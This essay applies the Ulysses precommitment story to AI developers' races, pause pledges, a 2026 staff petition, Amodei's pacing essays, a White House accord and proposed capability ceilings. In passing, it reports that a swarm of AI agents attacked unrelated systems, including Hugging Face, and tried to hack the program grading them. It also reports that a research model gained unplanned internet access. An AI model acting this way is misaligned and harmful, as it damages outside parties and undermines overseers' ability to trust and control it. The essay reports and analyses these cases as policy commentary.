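The reader who asked what would happen if Ulysses turned the ship back also suggested that he might hire a new crew who didn't know about the danger. The same comment quotes a children's story by Arnold Lobel in which Frog puts cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them. "But we can open the box", says Toad. Frog finally gives the cookies to the birds, and Toad goes home to bake a cake. Toad's objection applies to Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic can amend it, and OpenAI's new board looks a little like the new crew.

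### A race is not a temptation

Ulysses and Toad both struggle with their own later wishes. A developer in a capabilities race, where each company speeds up for fear of falling behind, may have no such struggle. A simple game with invented numbers shows the difference. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

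| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8 each | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | 3 each |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (10 against 8) or races (3 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, although both would prefer the 8 they would get by both holding back. Neither has reversed its preferences. A could have worked this out a year earlier and would have made the same choice.

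This is why precommitment does not help here. In the earlier launch example, a fine made the developer better off by its own original judgement. But if A vows to hold back and B races anyway, A's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and B's rises from 3 to 10.

A conditional vow works better. Suppose each developer promises to hold back as long as the other does, and each can check. A then has to choose between 8 if both hold back and 3 if both race, because B will race as soon as A does. If A could race in secret for one round, it would gain 2 in that round and lose 5 in every round after B found out. Cheating would still be attractive if one round could settle the race, so the checks have to work quickly.

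A law could have the same effect. A fine of slightly more than 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice for both developers, and both should welcome it because they would end up with 8. If only A faced the fine, it would end up with 1. A company can therefore ask for regulation and refuse to pause alone without contradicting itself, though this does not show that any particular company is sincere when it asks.

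Anthropic's policy describes its situation in roughly these terms, as a "collective action problem". Karnofsky disagrees with his employer's wording, or at least with the usual version of the game. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one company's pause as an opportunity. That is also true of B in the table, so his objection must be that these companies would keep racing even if everyone else offered to stop. If B thought the dangers were exaggerated and valued a joint pause at only 2, it would prefer the race, which it values at 3. A conditional promise from A would not change B's choice, but a rule that B could not refuse might.

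The table includes only what the developers gain, but Anthropic has argued publicly that a lone pause could leave the whole world less safe. This is possible but needs some support. A pause removes whatever danger the company's next model would have added, so the world is worse off only if that benefit is smaller than the loss of the company's safety research and its influence on others. One commenter pointed out that caution is not a fixed trait of a company. If a careful developer keeps up with a careless one by moving just as fast, it is hard to say in what sense it is still careful.

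A pause might also alarm governments into acting, but Karnofsky expects that a pause now would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and hire. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and has listed some in a private document, but he does not trust himself to define them well enough to commit to pausing in advance. His argument is strongest when several companies are level, and weaker when one company has a long lead and could stop for a while and still be ahead. A long lead is one of the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

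### Whether anyone would believe the promise

Conditional promises depend on each side believing the other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince hostile governments of a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The promise would not limit how fast the United States developed AI. They worry that a government that feared such a threat might attack first.

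One way for a country to bind itself is to make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people who already hold it. Like Circe, foreign governments would foresee someone else's change of heart, but unlike her, they could not tell anyone to tighten the ropes.

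Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make threatening other countries very difficult or impossible. These are closer to Ulysses's rope, but the strongest versions rely on technology that does not yet exist. They conclude that a credible promise would be hard to make if everyone were certain that America alone would gain such power. It would be easier if America's adversaries were unsure, since a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking.

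Reputation was the main thing holding Anthropic to its promise to pause, and the penalty for breaking that promise did not grow with the commercial value of its models. Rivals deciding whether to hold back in return would have had good reason to ask what else would make Anthropic keep its word.

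## Calls to slow AI development and new limits, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, more than a thousand people who build AI for a living published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government for a way to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request for an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

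### The staff petition

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signature list on the first day. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, another 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

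Most people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause were asking others to stop. This time the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models. Any tools Washington helped build would restrain these signatories' own work, so Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others fits them less well.

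The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but none of them promised to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote beside her signature that such tools would give society "valuable optionality", and that building them was separate from deciding to use them. By Elster's conditions, this is not self-binding, because it adds an option without removing any.

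The option is worth having because no company can create it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories made this point themselves. "We can't do this unless everyone does", wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Stephanie Chan of Google added that antitrust law hinders coordination. A conditional commitment would be possible if the tools let each developer check what the others are doing. The petition comes a step before precommitment, because the tools, like Ulysses' rope, must exist before developers can use them to bind themselves.

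The comments beside the signatures also show how little the signatories agreed on. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace development could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, worried that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into a few hands. The number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would want to use it at any given time.

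### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday, September 12, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could turn the entire internet into a network of hijacked machines.

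Amodei still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Unlike Odysseus, who changed his mind at the mast only in favor of going to the island, Amodei moved towards caution, and he says he did so because of new facts.

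His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

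By September, Amodei had committed Anthropic only to the first step, monitoring by evaluators, and the company had asked governments to require it of other companies. Evaluators can report publicly whether a company is keeping its commitments, but their presence does not slow it down. The steps that would slow Anthropic all depend on others. This is defensible in a race, but it left Anthropic with no commitment to slow down on its own.

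In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the outline voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time. On the third step of the September plan, he credits the White House with moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

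In the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. He gives no test for when this promise would apply. The promise also depends on a belief that competition and revenue could easily influence, since a company that profits from building AI has a strong incentive to keep believing it can do so safely. Odysseus guarded against this kind of influence by ordering his crew to keep him tied up whatever he said while he could hear the Sirens.

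Amodei relies more on reputation than on binding commitments. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

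### Who gains from a slowdown

Rival executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay. Altman had told reporters in July that he had spoken to White House officials about the need for pacing and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios.

Dave Karpf was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that a race for market share gives companies bad incentives, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters, so a slowdown might suit it very well. Karpf's main question was whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

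How far a limit protects the leader depends partly on its form. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on a hypothetical scale of ability and a rival's score 90. A speed limit of 10 points a year keeps the rival 10 points behind for as long as both improve at the limit. At the same pace, a ceiling of 110 stops the leader after one year, and the rival catches up after two. Karpf's charge is therefore stronger against speed limits than against ceilings. Even so, the rival may prefer a speed limit to no limit, because the gap might otherwise grow every year if each of the leader's AIs can build a better successor.

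A company can both gain from a rule and be right to ask for it. In Schelling's example, a borrower wants to be open to lawsuits in order to get a loan. Karpf's objection matters more to the question of who should write the rule, because a leading company would know enough to choose the rule's form and have a reason to choose one that suits it.

### Four restraints compared

By early December developers had paused training, let outsiders in, signed an accord with the White House and proposed limits on ability.

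| Restraint | Who enforces it | Can the developer undo it? | When it ends | What it requires of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Yes | The later one ended on 1 October | Nothing |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Evaluators can publish, but cannot stop anything | Presumably, since Anthropic invited them | Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | The companies and the auditors they hire | Yes, it is voluntary | The accord set no date | The same steps from all six signatories |
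| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nobody yet | Nothing is in force | Each limit would lift once a developer showed adequate safeguards | The same limits for every company that agrees |

Of the four, only OpenAI's pauses stopped any training. OpenAI (November 2026) explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, had reported an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. These pauses show that a leading company can stop on its own for a week or two without obvious disaster. They provide little evidence about a year-long pause, which is closer to what Amodei wants and to what Anthropic said in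 February it could not manage alone.

The September pause was a reaction to an incident, not the result of an earlier promise, so it was not precommitment. OpenAI made lasting changes afterwards. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. It can also cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That system lets OpenAI stop quickly, but only if it chooses to, whereas Ulysses's ropes held him until somebody else undid them.

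The evaluators at Anthropic have more independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. It can redact confidential material and ask for delays in publication. OpenAI's agreements give at least some support to Amodei's view that companies copy each other's safety practices.

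Unlike bank examiners, however, METR has no legal authority and works at Anthropic by invitation. Its staff can warn the public that Anthropic is breaking a promise, but they cannot order it to stop. Homer's sailors had wax in their ears, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access hears roughly what employees hear, including the good reasons for going faster. Its independence has to come from something else, such as who pays it and whether its staff hope to work for the company one day. If every leading developer had evaluators, the information they provided would let each developer see whether the others were holding back, and a conditional promise would become much easier to believe.

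The White House preferred company promises to legislation. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, President Trump hosted the heads of AI companies on 29 September and published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed. Some later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX rather than xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the accord kept the United States to self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

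A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In early December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

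None of these steps requires a company to train more slowly. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. But the accord puts six rivals under the same deadlines, so none of them falls behind by complying. Anthropic's old promise to pause never had that advantage. Washington has so far neither made the accord binding nor added an actual limit. If it did both, the result would look much more like the fine on both racers that makes holding back worthwhile.

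### A ceiling measured by prediction

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. By itself, that statement is what Elster called a decision to decide. The limits would be more than that if companies adopted them and someone other than the companies judged the safeguards.

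Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and one that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of about 5. A limit based on perplexity would presumably set a minimum score, and no developer's model could go below it until the developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

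Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to collaborate. But he objected in Anthropic (December 2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a perplexity floor would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the floor could stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power to have the model practise tasks instead, which might make the model more capable without changing its score.

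Kaplan's objections are serious, but testing for dangerous abilities has problems too. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its tests produced results too unclear to persuade anyone. Perplexity gives a single number that two companies can compare, but it is only loosely connected to danger. A developer that wanted to escape its commitment could dispute the results of ability tests or work around a perplexity limit. Using both measures might make this harder, though companies would still have to agree on whose tests counted.

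### Who is Ulysses now

People arguing for a slowdown used other comparisons. Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote beside his signature on the petition that "Seat belts and speed limits save lives", and Ullas Gargi of Meta cited the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Amodei used a voyage in his November essay, writing that at the most treacherous stretch of the journey, people need to steer well and also slow down enough to navigate. His comparison requires people to be able to steer, whereas Odysseus escaped because he could not.

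Other writers used the Sirens to express different worries about AI. Gamburd's essay on unread machine proofs responded to a proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September. About ten thousand software agents had worked for 88 hours to show that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified the 166-page proof. Training AI with a proof checker rewards any proof that passes, whether or not a person can follow it. Gamburd places the turning point "where the understanding leaves" rather than where the machine enters.

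Gamburd also writes that the Enlightenment bound itself to the mast of mathematics, its best example of knowledge that anyone could check. This binding is a form of dependence rather than restraint, and the danger is that if mathematics falls, the Enlightenment's confidence in human reason may fall with it. In Homer, by contrast, Odysseus survives the wreck of his ship by floating away on the mast.

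In June, Edward Chang had applied the story to AI systems themselves. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes a layer of software that checks an AI system's goals before the system acts on them. People could revise its rules through a "Value Revision Channel", but some rules would be protected from later changes. Chang calls this "value binding" and models it on Odysseus. The paper argues that if a person who asks for a change is "predictably captured by the environment", refusing the request protects that person's agency.

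Chang's rule could restrain the developer as well as the machine, although it sounds as if it ties up only the machine. A company that wanted to weaken its model's safeguards because a rival had just released something better might be the captured reviser he has in mind. As with Waldron's citizens, it is hard to tell when a reviser has been captured. If the system decides, it has a reason to refuse corrections that it ought to accept. If people decide, Chang needs to say which people, and his answer, "legitimate governance", leaves most of that question open. The developer could also presumably train another model without the layer.

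The economist Dani Rodrik uses Ulysses to argue that people must restrain themselves, according to Sinha (2026) in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) describes asking his chatbot how to deal with an imagined shortage of care workers. It produced a costed memo and, without being asked, a political strategy for selling the plan. At his request, it also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh hard. He fears that people who hand over such work will lose the understanding that comes from doing it, and he refuses to accept a world "in which we cede too much" to AI.

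The parable suits this problem rather well. A student who uses AI to meet a midnight deadline gets help immediately but loses a skill gradually, so she may well want a rule in September that she will resent in December. Rodrik also compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs. That problem differs because an athlete may take drugs only because competitors do, and would need the competitors tested as well. A junior lawyer whose colleagues all draft with AI probably faces both the temptation of immediate help and the pressure to keep up.

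Aditya Sinha likes Rodrik's image but thinks it leaves out the sailors. Ulysses did not resist the song, he writes, and "the ropes were in the hands of others". His everyday example is the Indian law under which 12 percent of a worker's basic pay goes into a retirement fund before it reaches the worker's bank account. People who use AI usually have no such help, since each of them hears the song alone. (He also mentions a man who puts his alarm clock across the room, which rather counts against him, because that man needs nobody else.)

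Sinha therefore wants regulators to decide which tasks people must still be able to do themselves. His model is aviation, where a pilot must have logged three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Other professions could require a set number of cases, drafts or audits done without AI, and universities could return to supervised written and oral exams. A requirement across a profession would also help with the competitive problem, because every firm would lose the same amount of time to it.

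Requiring people to practice without AI has a drawback that is partly obscured in the aviation example. A manual landing in good weather hardly affects the passengers, but a patient whose doctor works unaided may get a worse diagnosis than the AI would have given. Regulators would have to consider this when choosing the practice cases. They would also be binding many people who never asked for it. Odysseus gave the order himself before he reached the island, while Sinha's student and junior lawyer would start out with the restrictions already in place.
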